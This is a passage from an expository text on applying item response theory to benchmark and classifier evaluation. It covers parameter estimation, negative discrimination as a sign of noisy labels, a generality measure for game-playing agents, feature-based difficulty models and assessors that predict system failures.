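A similar problem can arise between systems. Takayama and Shimizu warn that their error estimates for items assume that different models are independent, although many language models are related. Two models that make almost identical errors, such as the pair from Google and Writer that Kim and colleagues found, would count as two separate test takers.

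The remaining assumption is the shape of the curve, which is partly a convention. Birnbaum points out that an analyst may choose any convenient rising curve for any one item, because that choice only defines the ability scale. Once the scale is fixed, the curves of all other items are matters of fact, and the logistic formula may fit them badly.

*Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (Wu, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes some alternatives to the two-parameter formula. One raises the formula to a power that reflects how many steps an item requires, which makes the curve asymmetrical when a system must get several steps right. Another lets the chance of success fall again at high ability. Wu and colleagues also used a neural network to learn the curves from the data, and on an eighth-grade mathematics test it learned asymmetrical ones.

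### Fitting the whole table

Estimation starts from the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed table. It is the product of the row probabilities over all systems:

$$L = \prod_i \prod_j P_{ij}^{\,x_{ij}}\,(1-P_{ij})^{1-x_{ij}}$$

The best-fitting abilities and item parameters are those that make *L* as large as possible. If the abilities were known, finding the item parameters would be a routine calculation, and the reverse is also true. Birnbaum's method alternates between the two. For the two-parameter model it works as follows:

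1. Give each system a provisional ability, based for example on its number of right answers.
2. Treat these abilities as known, and find the difficulty and discrimination that make each item's column of answers most probable. The fitted curve must predict the number of systems that solved the item, and also the sum of their abilities.
3. Treat the item parameters as known, and find the ability that makes each system's row of answers most probable.
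4. Return to step 2 with the new abilities, and continue until the numbers settle.

Birnbaum reports that Frederic Lord applied a similar procedure to 3,000 people's answers to 90 questions, which required a computer program.

The table alone does not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the formulas use only the differences between abilities and difficulties. In the two-parameter model, doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations has no effect on the predictions either. Analysts therefore set the scale by convention, usually by giving the abilities in some reference group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.2 then means only that a system is 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average.

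Reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination also leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Many analysts prevent this reversal by allowing only positive discriminations. Lalor and colleagues do so by giving discrimination a log-normal distribution, which has only positive values. The restriction keeps high ability at the top of the scale, but the fitted model cannot represent an item on which weaker systems do better.

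Some rows and columns have no finite solution. If a system solves every item, its results become more probable the higher its ability, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. Similarly, all four systems solved item 5 in the invented matrix, so its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. Takayama and Shimizu note that the alternating procedure may also settle on values that are not the best possible, because the formula multiplies two unknowns, discrimination and ability.

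Estimating everything together also has a subtler flaw. Each new system adds an unknown ability, so with a fixed number of items, the usual guarantee that more data will lead to the right answer does not hold. In 1981 Bock and Aitkin proposed a remedy that is still standard, which is to assume that abilities follow some distribution, such as a normal curve, average over it to estimate the item parameters, and then estimate each system's ability.

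Bayesian methods extend this idea to the items. The analyst states in advance how plausible different parameter values are, and the method combines this prior distribution with the observed answers. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) describes a common choice, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for ability and a much wider one for difficulty. This gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single number. Even a system with a perfect score gets a finite ability estimate, because the prior makes extreme values implausible.

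The exact Bayesian answer is too hard to compute, and drawing random samples from it is slow on large tables. Variational inference approximates the exact answer with a simpler distribution, typically a separate normal curve for each parameter, and adjusts the means and variances to fit it as closely as possible. Lalor and Rodriguez fitted the Rasch model to simulated tables with 100 systems and more than 100,000 items in under a minute on a graphics processor, while a popular older package failed beyond 1,000 items. Wu and colleagues report speedups of up to 200 times over conventional methods.

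This faster method is less accurate because it fits separate normal curves, which ignore any connection between the parameters. It also isn't always used for the larger models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted three IRT models to each of 53 response matrices. It used variational inference for the Rasch model but estimated only the most probable parameter values for the two- and three-parameter models.

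The shortage of systems remains a problem even with faster software. Livingston writes that most experts would want at least 150 responses per item for the Rasch model and 250 for the two-parameter model, and that many would ask for more. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues fitted three-parameter curves with 128 classifiers. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of systems, so halving that error takes four times as many systems. The error in the abilities shrank with the square root of the number of items. Benchmarks usually have many items and few systems, so their ability estimates are more precise than their item parameter estimates. Running the same system again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase the number of systems.

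### Two systems with the same score

The two-parameter model can give different ability estimates to systems with the same average score. In an invented example, four items all have difficulty 0. Items 1 and 2 have a discrimination of 0.5, and items 3 and 4 have a discrimination of 2. System E solves only items 1 and 2, and system F solves only items 3 and 4, so both score 50%.

With the item parameters known, the most probable ability is the value of $\theta$ at which the logarithm of the row probability stops rising. Setting its slope to zero gives

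$$\sum_j a_j P_j(\theta) = \sum_j a_j x_j$$

The right-hand side is the system's score with each right answer weighted by the item's discrimination. The left-hand side is the weighted score that the model expects at ability $\theta$. For system E the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5\theta}} + \frac{4}{1+e^{-2\theta}} = 1$$

At an ability of 0, the left-hand side is 2.5, which is too high. It falls to 1.51 at −0.5 and reaches 1.00 at about −0.86. For system F, the right-hand side is 2 + 2 = 4, and by symmetry the solution is about +0.86. The Rasch model would give both systems an ability of 0 because it assigns equal abilities to systems with equal totals on the same items.

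At an ability of −0.86, system E has a 39% chance of solving each of the first two items and a 15% chance of solving each of the others. Its expected score under the model is therefore 1.1 items, but it solved two. Part of E's success in effect counts as luck, because weak systems often solve items 1 and 2. F's successes count for more because a system as weak as E would solve both items 3 and 4 only about 2% of the time.

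Four answers are nevertheless very little evidence for a gap of 1.72. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, use the standard formula for the uncertainty of an ability estimate:

$$SE(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2 P_j(\theta)\,[1-P_j(\theta)]}}$$

It gives 0.93 for both E and F, which is more than the distance of either estimate from zero. Balkır and colleagues use such figures to calculate the probability that one system is better than another. Here that probability is about 90%, below the 95% confidence they require for a ranking. Even 90% is too high, because the formula relies on an approximation that needs many more than four items. Comparing likelihoods directly also gives only weak evidence of a difference, since the observed answers are just 3.2 times as probable under the two estimated abilities as they would be if both abilities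 were 0.

A Bayesian analysis would give a smaller gap. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable abilities are about −0.5 and +0.5.

The gap also depends on the discriminations, which are assumed to be known in the example. If they were 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5, the abilities would be only −0.31 and +0.31. An evaluator who estimates discriminations from a hundred systems could easily mistake one set of values for the other on individual items, and the standard error above does not include this uncertainty. The direction of the gap is therefore reasonable if the first two items are poor tests of ability, but its size is unreliable.

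Birnbaum gives a more extreme case, with discriminations of 100, 100, 1 and 1, where the ranking depends almost entirely on the first two items and the other two only break ties. He adds that real tests have more items and less extreme weights, so many weaker items together can usually reverse an ordering based on a few strong ones.

The same effect appears in real data. Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against the average probability that each model gave to the right option. The points split into branches, so models with similar averages had clearly different abilities. Many of the models on the upper branch derived from Mistral's models. When they weighted the average by discrimination, the branches nearly merged. They point out that this result follows from the equation for ability, so it is not independent evidence that the weights are right.

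The right-hand side of the equation contains the items' discriminations but not their difficulties, so a system's ability is not simply the hardness of the items it solves. If two systems take the same test, and one solves only two easy items while the other solves only two equally discriminating hard ones, the two-parameter model gives them the same ability. Difficulty matters when systems take different tests. A system that solves half of a set of items with difficulty 1 has an ability of 1, while a system that solves half of a set with difficulty 0 has an ability of 0.

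A guessing parameter can even favour the system that solves the easy items. In the three-parameter model, the weight of an item becomes

$$w_j(\theta) = a_j\,\frac{P_j^{*}(\theta)}{P_j(\theta)}$$

where $P_j^{*}$ is the chance of success without guessing. On Birnbaum's story, the fraction is the probability that a right answer came from knowledge. For the item with *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1, the weight is 1.97 for a system of ability 4 but only 0.05 for a system of ability 0, whose rare successes are nearly all guesses. Livingston warns that scoring by response pattern can go wrong when a test taker solves hard items and misses easy ones. Such a pattern is improbable at every level of ability, so the best-fitting value may be far from the truth.

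### Partial credit and continuous scores

A grader may award an essay 0 to 4 points, or a program may score a translation anywhere between 0 and 1. Converting such scores to 0 or 1 would discard information.

IRT has long had partial-credit models for scores with a few fixed levels. These models use a separate curve for each score above the lowest. *SMART* (2025), a method that predicts the difficulty of exam questions with simulated students, uses a partial-credit model from 1992. That model keeps the discrimination parameter but adds a step parameter for each score level, so moving from 2 points to 3 may require a larger gain in ability than moving from 1 to 2. Models for continuous scores use a probability distribution over the range from 0 to 1.

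Classifiers often report a probability for each class, and a classifier that gives the right class 99% does better than one that gives it 51%. *β³-IRT* (Chen, Filho and colleagues, 2019) models these probabilities directly and uses the estimated abilities to judge how good each classifier's probabilities are. The model also allows a wider variety of curves than the logistic formula. It fitted every dataset from an online exam platform better than a more standard two-parameter model did.

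*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) keeps the usual logistic curve for the average score, so ability and difficulty keep their usual meaning, and changes only how individual scores vary around that curve. These scores include the probability that a language model gives to the right option and its success rate over repeated attempts. The paper finds that this model needs significantly fewer test takers than one that uses only right and wrong answers, which is a considerable advantage when few systems are available. For errors with no upper limit, such as errors in predicting a price, Lalor and colleagues point to models based on the gamma distribution.

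The distribution used in *β³-IRT* and *Item Response Scaling Laws*, called the beta distribution, has trouble with scores of exactly 0 or 1. Balkır and colleagues instead use a normal distribution around the logistic curve. If the expected score is $\mu$, its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = k\,\mu(1-\mu)$$

When *k* is 1, the scores are as noisy as right or wrong answers with the same mean, and smaller values mean more precise scores. The researchers used this model for adaptive testing, in which a program chooses each item based on the ability estimated so far, and tried it on 21 language models and five text-generation benchmarks. With about 2% of the items, adaptive testing produced rankings that had an average correlation of 0.75 with those from the full benchmarks, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen items and 0.71 for a fixed set of informative ones. The 2% figure leaves out the work of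 first running other models on every item, so the method saves work overall only after about 70 further evaluations.

Continuous scores can also change what the ability estimate measures. For the same 22 models, Takayama and Shimizu had option probabilities from the Hugging Face leaderboard and right-or-wrong answers from HELM. Ability estimates tended to be higher with the HELM records. A model that assigns 60% probability to the correct option scores 0.6 when the probability is used directly and 1 when the answer is marked right or wrong. When the researchers converted the probabilities to right-or-wrong answers, the accuracies from the two sources were much closer, although differences remained for individual models and subjects.

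## What item response theory showed about classifiers

Machine learning researchers had a measure of how hard an item is before they turned to IRT. Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier proposed it in 2014 and called it instance hardness. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe it as the average error of a varied set of classifiers on a single item. A classifier is a program that assigns each item to a class, such as "healthy" or "ill". For *m* classifiers and a response matrix with entries $x_{ij}$, the hardness of item *j* is one minus its column average:

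$$h_j = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_{ij}$$

The formula gives the fraction of classifiers that fail an item, regardless of which ones fail. An item that only the best tenth of classifiers solve therefore has the same hardness, 0.9, as a mislabeled item whose wrong label only a weak tenth happen to predict. IRT can distinguish the two because discrimination is positive for the first item and negative for the second.

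Prudêncio, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Usó first applied IRT to classifiers in 2015. Their test takers were random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the answer, and the forests differed only in the number of trees. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study used the two-parameter model on a set of heart disease records, with false items added to test whether IRT would identify them as noise. Estimated ability rose smoothly with the number of trees. This result was easy to predict, and because the classifiers were so similar, the study could not show how well IRT handles test takers that work in different ways.

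### A pool of 128 classifiers and seven artificial ones

For the 2016 study, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained 128 classifiers from 15 families, including decision trees, neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour methods. They reached this number by varying the settings of each technique, so many of the classifiers were close variants of one another. To avoid testing a classifier on items it had seen in training, they split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

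They also added seven artificial classifiers whose quality they knew in advance. One used the official classes to get every item right, and another used them to get every item wrong. Three guessed at random, in proportion to the size of each class. Of the last two, one always answered with the most common class and the other with the rarest. The researchers expected the perfect classifier to get the highest ability and the always-wrong one the lowest.

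The study covered nine datasets and reported two in detail. Cassini is an artificial set of 200 points in a plane, divided into three classes. The researchers added noise to 10% of the points. Heart-Statlog holds the records of 270 patients, each described by 13 attributes and assigned to one of two classes. The researchers fitted the three-parameter model to each dataset with Birnbaum's alternating method.

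### Items on which weaker classifiers did better

On the Cassini data, 180 items had positive discrimination and 20 had negative. Those 20 were exactly the noisy items, although the fitting software was given only the table of right and wrong answers.

The study gives the fitted parameters for six Cassini items, labelled *a* to *f*. The last column below shows the result of the three-parameter formula for a classifier of ability 0, roughly the middle of the scale.

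| Item | Guessing | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of success at ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.18 | −1.06 | 18.70 | 100% |
| b | 0.71 | 0.89 | 13.67 | 71% |
| c | 0.00 | −2.12 | 6.81 | 100% |
| d | 0.05 | −0.03 | 5.11 | 57% |
| e | 0 | −1.00 | −1.57 | 17% |
| f | 0 | −2.11 | −1.71 | 3% |

Items *c* and *f* have almost the same difficulty, but a classifier of middling ability nearly always solves *c* and nearly always fails *f*. When an item has negative discrimination, a low difficulty means that only very weak classifiers are likely to solve it. In that case, the difficulty parameter doesn't measure difficulty in the ordinary sense, and instance hardness would be the better guide to how many classifiers fail.

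Martínez-Plumed and colleagues show how a negative discrimination can arise. Suppose two patients have identical measurements, but one belongs to the class "ill" and the other to "healthy". A classifier that relies only on the measurements gives both the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. If the chance of success on the first patient follows the two-parameter curve, the chance on the second is

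$$1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{a(\theta-b)}}$$

This is another two-parameter curve with the same difficulty $b$ and a discrimination of $-a$, so if stronger classifiers tend to get the first patient right, they must tend to get the second wrong.

Some items in the Heart data had negative discrimination even though the researchers had added no noise. These were usually patients whose class differed from that of most patients with similar measurements. Such a record may contain an error, such as the wrong class, or it may correctly describe an unusual patient whom the few available measurements could not distinguish from the others. Researchers have since used negative discrimination to look for label errors in AI benchmarks.

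The guessing parameter had little relation to the chance of guessing correctly. Its values for the six items ranged from 0 to 0.71, whereas guessing among three classes would suggest values near one third. A classifier that guesses in proportion to class size has a 40% chance of being right on any Cassini item from the two larger classes and a 20% chance on any item from the smallest, but the fitted curve for item *b* puts the random classifiers' chance at 71%.

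Averaged over all 200 items, the predictions for the three random classifiers were 0.35, 0.36 and 0.36. Their expected accuracy was $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.36$, so the model predicted overall accuracy well even though its predictions for individual items were wrong. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that the guessing parameter is only an extra degree of freedom that helps the curve fit. They add that the always-wrong classifier makes the usual interpretation even less plausible, since its chance of success is zero however many classes there are.

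### Why the perfect classifier did not get the highest ability

Ability and accuracy were strongly correlated on both datasets, but many ordinary classifiers had higher estimated abilities than the perfect classifier. The always-wrong classifier did not have the lowest estimated ability.

Item *e* shows why. According to its curve, a classifier of ability −1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one of ability 2 has a 0.9% chance. A right answer is therefore about 56 times as likely at the lower ability, so it lowers the ability estimate. A wrong answer is about twice as likely at the higher ability, so it raises the estimate, though less strongly.

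The effect also follows from the equation for ability in the two-parameter model, which weights each right answer by the item's discrimination. The weight is −1.57 for item *e*. For example, an invented test with the same share of noisy items as Cassini has 18 ordinary items with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.57, and two noisy items with difficulty −1 and discrimination −1.57. Each right answer on a noisy item cancels a right answer on an ordinary one.

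| Ordinary items solved | Noisy items solved | Accuracy | Ability from all 20 items | Ability from the 18 ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 100% | 1.34 | no upper limit |
| 18 | 0 | 90% | no upper limit | no upper limit |
| 17 | 0 | 85% | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| 16 | 0 | 80% | 1.34 | 1.32 |

The perfect classifier has the same ability as one that scores 80% and a lower ability than one that scores 85%. The classifier with the highest ability solves every ordinary item and misses both noisy ones.

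Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reran their analysis without the items that had negative discrimination. On both datasets, the perfect classifier then had the highest ability and the always-wrong one the lowest. This does not show that the removed items were faulty. When every remaining item has positive discrimination, a right answer can never lower an ability estimate, so a classifier that makes no mistakes must rank first whichever items the researchers removed.

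The researchers came to defend the original result. They argue that a classifier that gets everything right on noisy data has either cheated or overfitted, meaning it has learned the accidents of the data along with the pattern. Their perfect classifier had been given the answers. Good classifiers make mistakes on noisy items, so they think it makes sense to demote one that doesn't. They call their expectation that the perfect classifier would come first "a wrong premise".

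This is convincing for Cassini, where the researchers knew which items were noisy. A classifier that had learned the real pattern would disagree with the noisy labels, and agreement would be luck or something worse. For the Heart data, the researchers admit they can't be sure whether the items with negative discrimination are noise or unusual cases with correct labels. If a patient really is ill and most good classifiers miss it, a correct diagnosis is valuable, and a measure of quality should not count it as a fault.

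A dataset of liver patients called ilpd makes the objection more serious. Cardoso and colleagues scored classifiers on it by their true score, the number of items that the fitted model expects a classifier of a given ability to solve:

$$TS_i = \sum_j P_j(\theta_i)$$

The perfect classifier had the lowest true score, below even the classifier that was always wrong. Removing the items with negative discrimination put the perfect classifier above the always-wrong one. The dataset contains 416 liver patients and 167 other people. Cardoso and colleagues suspect that this imbalance produced the negative values, because classifiers usually do worst on the rarer class. If so, some of the items with negative discrimination may be people without liver disease whose records are correct, and the perfect classifier lost credit for classifying them correctly.

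The class-imbalance explanation doesn't hold in general, though. Across the 60 datasets, average discrimination was slightly lower where the rarest class made up a larger share of the items (correlation −0.24). If imbalance were the main cause, the correlation should be positive.

Restricting discrimination to positive values, as is common, would also remove the penalty, because an item that strong classifiers fail then tends to get a weight near zero. But the model would no longer identify the noisy items in the Cassini data. An evaluator can also allow negative values when fitting the model, inspect the items that have them, and drop only those with a demonstrable fault before estimating ability.

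According to the 2016 study, removing such items may make ability more reliable than accuracy for choosing the best classifier, but a more extensive analysis is needed before drawing conclusions. The study expresses more doubt about removing them from training data.

### Accuracy at each level of difficulty

A single ability estimate, like an average, does not show where a classifier fails. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore drew a classifier characteristic curve for each classifier, which plots its accuracy against item difficulty. To draw it, they took these steps:

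1. Fit the IRT model and set aside the items with negative discrimination.
2. Sort the remaining items by difficulty and divide them into six groups of equal size.
3. Calculate the classifier's accuracy in each group, and plot it against the group's average difficulty.

They drew the curves for eight real classifiers and a random one on the Heart data. All the real classifiers did well in the two easiest groups. J48, a decision tree, did very well on easy items but began to struggle at medium difficulty. In the fifth group, a neural network and a support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible margin, were still right every time, while the two weakest real classifiers were right 81% of the time.

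A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the class of the two most similar patients in the training data, had the most striking curve. It was the best classifier on items of low and medium difficulty but the second-worst on the hardest group. This drop was hard to see from its overall accuracy of 93%, which was close to the 96% or 97% of the three leaders.

The researchers suggest that an example's IRT difficulty may be related to how often its nearest neighbours belong to the same class. A patient surrounded by patients of the other class would then count as hard, and a nearest-neighbour method will almost certainly misclassify that patient. A different set of classifiers might have produced different difficulty estimates.

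The smaller differences in these curves are less reliable. On the hardest items, the random forest scored 83%, the neural network 81% and the support vector machine 78%. With at most 46 patients in the group, the gap between first and third is two or three patients, which could easily be chance. The hardest group was also only moderately hard, with an average difficulty of 0.54.

A second version of the curve plots accuracy against discrimination and includes items with negative discrimination. The classifiers that did best on items with positive discrimination generally did worst on these, and the random classifier did best. This partly follows from the definition, since negative discrimination means that more able classifiers tend to get the item wrong. Items with very high discrimination separated the classifiers more clearly than items with moderate discrimination, so a few of them may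 be enough to tell two classifiers apart.

A hospital could in principle use such curves to choose a classifier for each patient, sending easy cases to one system and hard cases to another. It would need to know how hard a case is before knowing the right answer. The 2016 study proposes comparing the predictions of several classifiers or looking up similar cases of known difficulty, but it tests neither method.

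The researchers also concede that IRT is excessive for measuring difficulty alone. Their difficulty estimates correlated well with the share of classifiers that solved each item, which instance hardness gives with simple arithmetic. They see IRT's strength in the discrimination parameter and in what the abilities mean.

*Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019) develops the method further and compares its parameters with measures of instance hardness. Cardoso and colleagues call it the most complete paper of the series. It sets out a full procedure for applying IRT to machine learning experiments, with 128 classifiers from 11 families, 12 real datasets and one artificial dataset.

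Of the standard logistic models, the three-parameter version gave the most consistent results. This supports keeping the guessing parameter, but the 2016 finding is still a reason not to interpret it as the chance of a lucky guess. The 2019 paper warns that fitting software may find a poor solution, or none, when there are too many items. Cardoso and colleagues put the practical limit at about 1,000 items and used at most 500 per dataset. Faster software by Lalor and Rodriguez has since greatly raised that limit for the Rasch model.

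The paper names five uses for IRT in machine learning: improving classifiers, assembling sets of complementary algorithms, choosing a classifier, understanding what makes a dataset complex, and evaluation.

### A number for generality

The two-parameter model describes an item with two numbers, difficulty and discrimination, but a system with only one. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) added a second number for systems, generality. A system is general in this sense if it is consistently good at easy problems and fails only as problems become hard. The journal version is *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (2020).

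Calculators illustrate how generality relates to difficulty. A pocket calculator fails when numbers have too many digits, but people still consider it a general tool for multiplication. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general, because its failures would be unrelated to difficulty.

To measure generality, the researchers group the items by difficulty and calculate how much a system's scores vary within each group. If $\sigma_i^{[h]}$ is the standard deviation of system *i*'s scores on items of difficulty level *h*, its generality is

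$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{\sum_h \left(\sigma_i^{[h]}\right)^2}$$

The invented results below come from four systems that each played 40 games, ten at each of four difficulty levels. Each result is a win or a loss.

| System | Wins at level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (hardest) | Average | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% | infinite |
| H | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 3.1 |
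| I | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 1 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% | infinite |

The results of all four systems have the same average and the same overall variance, 0.25. Generality distinguishes G, which wins everything up to a certain level, from I, which wins half its games at every level. But the formula also assigns infinite generality to J, which wins the hard games and loses the easy ones, because it measures only whether a system behaves consistently within each level. A system that lost every game would also have infinite generality, so the number means little without the ability estimate and the curve of success against difficulty.

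Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used the steepness of that curve as a proxy for generality in part of their analysis. Steepness separates G from J if the direction of the slope counts.

Generality also contains information that the IRT model leaves out. If the model were exactly right and items at every difficulty level discriminated equally well, systems in the middle of the scale would all have nearly the same generality, because their curves would differ only in position. So differences in generality arise mainly where real results depart from the model.

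The researchers applied the measure to two collections of video games. For 49 Atari games, they gathered published results for about 40 learning methods and counted a method as successful on a game if it at least matched human performance. They had to drop eight of the games because every method succeeded or every method failed on them. The other collection came from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs played 49 games, with five attempts at each of a game's five levels.

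Negative discrimination appeared here too, in four of the 41 remaining Atari games and six of the 154 competition levels with varied results. Tennis, one of the four Atari games, had a difficulty of 8.22 and a discrimination of −0.13. A player needs fairly elaborate behaviour to win points, but a simple program can avoid heavy losses by never serving, which may be why weaker methods did comparatively well.

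Tennis had the highest difficulty of any Atari game in the study, yet its parameters give a method of ability 0 a 74% chance of matching human performance. The difficulty value is misleading for the same reason as in the Cassini data.

Some of the other estimates are hard to take literally. Difficulties in the competition ranged from −29.58 to 84.53, on a scale where one unit is normally the standard deviation of ability. Twenty-three programs are also far too few by Livingston's standard for this model. The researchers found no sign of poor fit, but a test of fit has little power with so few respondents. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern more broadly, noting that AI benchmark data often look quite different from human test data.

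The main finding was that ability and generality were almost uncorrelated (−0.16 for the Atari methods and −0.03 for the competition programs). This reassured the researchers because it suggested that progress on these games had not come mainly from specialising. However, the samples are too small to rule out a moderate trade-off between ability and generality. With 23 programs, a correlation of −0.03 is compatible with true values from about −0.44 to 0.39.

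In this study, ranking the classifiers by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by average score, so ability added little information. The researchers attributed this to the small number of items with negative discrimination.

The work on generality also complicates the earlier suggestion to remove such items. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo point out that an item may discriminate poorly because the systems are specialised rather than because the item is faulty. If one group of programs is good at puzzles and another at shooting games, a puzzle game may look like a bad test of overall ability, but removing it would make the systems appear more general than they are. They suggest that a negative discrimination value can also mean that an item is unlike all the others, in which case the benchmark may need more items like it.

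### Treating whole datasets as items

Researchers often compare a new classification method with older ones on 20 or 30 public datasets. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues complained in 2016 that most of these datasets do little to separate good methods from bad. They saw that IRT could treat a whole dataset as an item but left the idea for later work.

Cardoso and colleagues fitted IRT models separately to 60 of the 72 datasets in OpenML-CC18, a standard collection, and averaged the item parameters within each. Most of the classifiers they used to fit the models were neural networks, 120 in all, with between 1 and 120 layers. Only ten datasets had an average difficulty above zero, which the researchers interpret as a sign that few are truly challenging. But five of those ten, and no other datasets, had a negative average discrimination. An item with negative discrimination can be easy even if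 its difficulty value is high, so average difficulty is a poor guide to which datasets are hard when it combines items with positive and negative discrimination.

To combine the results, the researchers used Glicko-2, a rating system for chess players. Each dataset was a tournament in which every classifier played every other, and the one with the higher true score won. Random forests got the highest rating, and half of the datasets were enough for a comparable evaluation. However, the ratings depend on the order of the tournaments, and a benchmark's datasets have no natural order. Order matters in chess because players improve or decline over time.

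Pereira, de Queiroz and colleagues (2025) applied the original idea on a much larger scale in *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity*. They treated 509 classification datasets as the items and 95 classifiers as the test takers, and estimated each dataset's difficulty and discrimination. A classifier gets a high ability score if it does well on the hard datasets.

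The researchers then trained a separate model to predict a dataset's difficulty and discrimination from measures of its complexity. This model can estimate both values for a new dataset without fitting IRT again. Its predictions still depend on the original 95 classifiers, because their results determined the values it was trained on.

Pereira and colleagues also used the estimates to select two benchmarks of 30 datasets each, one for variety and one for difficulty, as an alternative to picking datasets at random from public collections. This gives researchers a reason to test on one dataset instead of another. But a classifier's performance on a dataset summarises its answers to many items, so this analysis cannot show which patients or pictures the classifier got wrong.

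## The case for rating what each item demands

Standard item response theory can't predict whether a system will solve an item that no system has attempted, because its formulas need the item's difficulty, which is estimated from earlier systems' results on that item. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress this limit in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026. It matters because people who use a language model mostly give it new items, such as their own questions and documents. They are also poor at guessing which ones it will get right. In one study that Zhou and colleagues cite, human predictions of GPT-4's performance were only marginally better than chance.

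An evaluator can examine a new item before any system answers it and record the features likely to make it hard. Methods for turning these features into predictions differ in how much they assume about items and systems.

### Difficulty as a sum of features

The linear logistic test model keeps the Rasch formula but calculates each item's difficulty from its features:

$$b_j = w_0 + \sum_k w_k\, q_{jk}$$

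Here $q_{jk}$ is the amount of feature *k* in item *j*, and $w_k$ is the difficulty that each unit of the feature adds. The analyst records the $q_{jk}$ values for all items in a table called the Q-matrix, then estimates the weights $w_k$ and the systems' abilities from the response matrix.

Addition problems make a simple example. Suppose the features are the number of digits in the longer number and the number of carries. Suppose also that the fitted model has a constant of −3 and weights of 0.4 per digit and 0.6 per carry, all invented for this example.

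| Problem | Digits | Carries | Difficulty | Chance of success at ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 + 52 | 2 | 0 | −2.2 | 90% |
| 478 + 356 | 3 | 2 | −0.6 | 65% |
| 587 + 646 | 3 | 3 | 0.0 | 50% |
| 6,847 + 5,376 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 27% |

The model can predict performance on the last problem even if no system has attempted it. It also needs far less data, because it estimates only three numbers for a test of 1,000 addition problems, while the Rasch model has to estimate 1,000 difficulties.

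However, the model must assign the same difficulty to any two problems with the same features. The sum 999 + 1 has three digits and three carries, so the model rates it as hard as 587 + 646, although anyone who notices that 999 is one short of 1,000 can answer at once. The model also gives each system a single ability, so it can't represent a system that handles long numbers well but often fails to carry. Its weights come from the results of a particular pool of systems, so a different pool may produce different weights. Psychometricians have developed extensions that address some of these limitations, including models that estimate a profile of skills for each test taker, but Zhou and colleagues note that few researchers have applied them to AI.

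Most benchmark items have no feature as easy to count as carries. *When AI Difficulty Is Easy* (Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary regression models to estimate IRT difficulty in areas ranging from classification to automated reasoning. The models learn from items of known difficulty and then estimate the difficulty of new ones. The aim was to tell whether a system had failed because an item was hard or for some other reason, such as reliance on a misleading cue. *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features* (Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo) uses a language model to annotate the features, partly to find out how much of a task's difficulty comes from its language.

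Regression removes the assumption that features combine linearly. But it is trained to predict IRT difficulties, which still depend on the pool of AI systems used to estimate them.

### Predicting success without a difficulty scale

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed predicting success directly. They introduced the assessor, a separate model that learns from evaluation records to estimate

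$$\hat{R}(r \mid \pi, \mu)$$

the probability that system $\pi$ will get result $r$ on problem $\mu$. They suggested that every deployed AI system should have its own assessor. One practical use is to reject requests that a system would probably get wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small language model, acting as an assessor for a larger one, rejected nearly half of the larger model's failures and so saved the cost of running it on them.

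Researchers usually judge an assessor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the assessor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. As *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains, the value is 0.5 when the scores are unrelated to the outcomes and 1 when every success outranks every failure. Suppose an assessor gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three items that the system solves, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it fails. The solved item has the higher score in five of the six pairs of a solved and a failed item, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

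Schellaert and colleagues trained an assessor on results from more than 100 BIG-bench tasks. It reached an AUROC of 0.61, and on unfamiliar tasks it did no better than the language models' own confidence. Zhou and colleagues describe the assessor more favourably, saying that it predicted accurately and surpassed the models' confidence, but they agree that assessors generally extrapolate poorly. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues have since built *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for comparing assessors.

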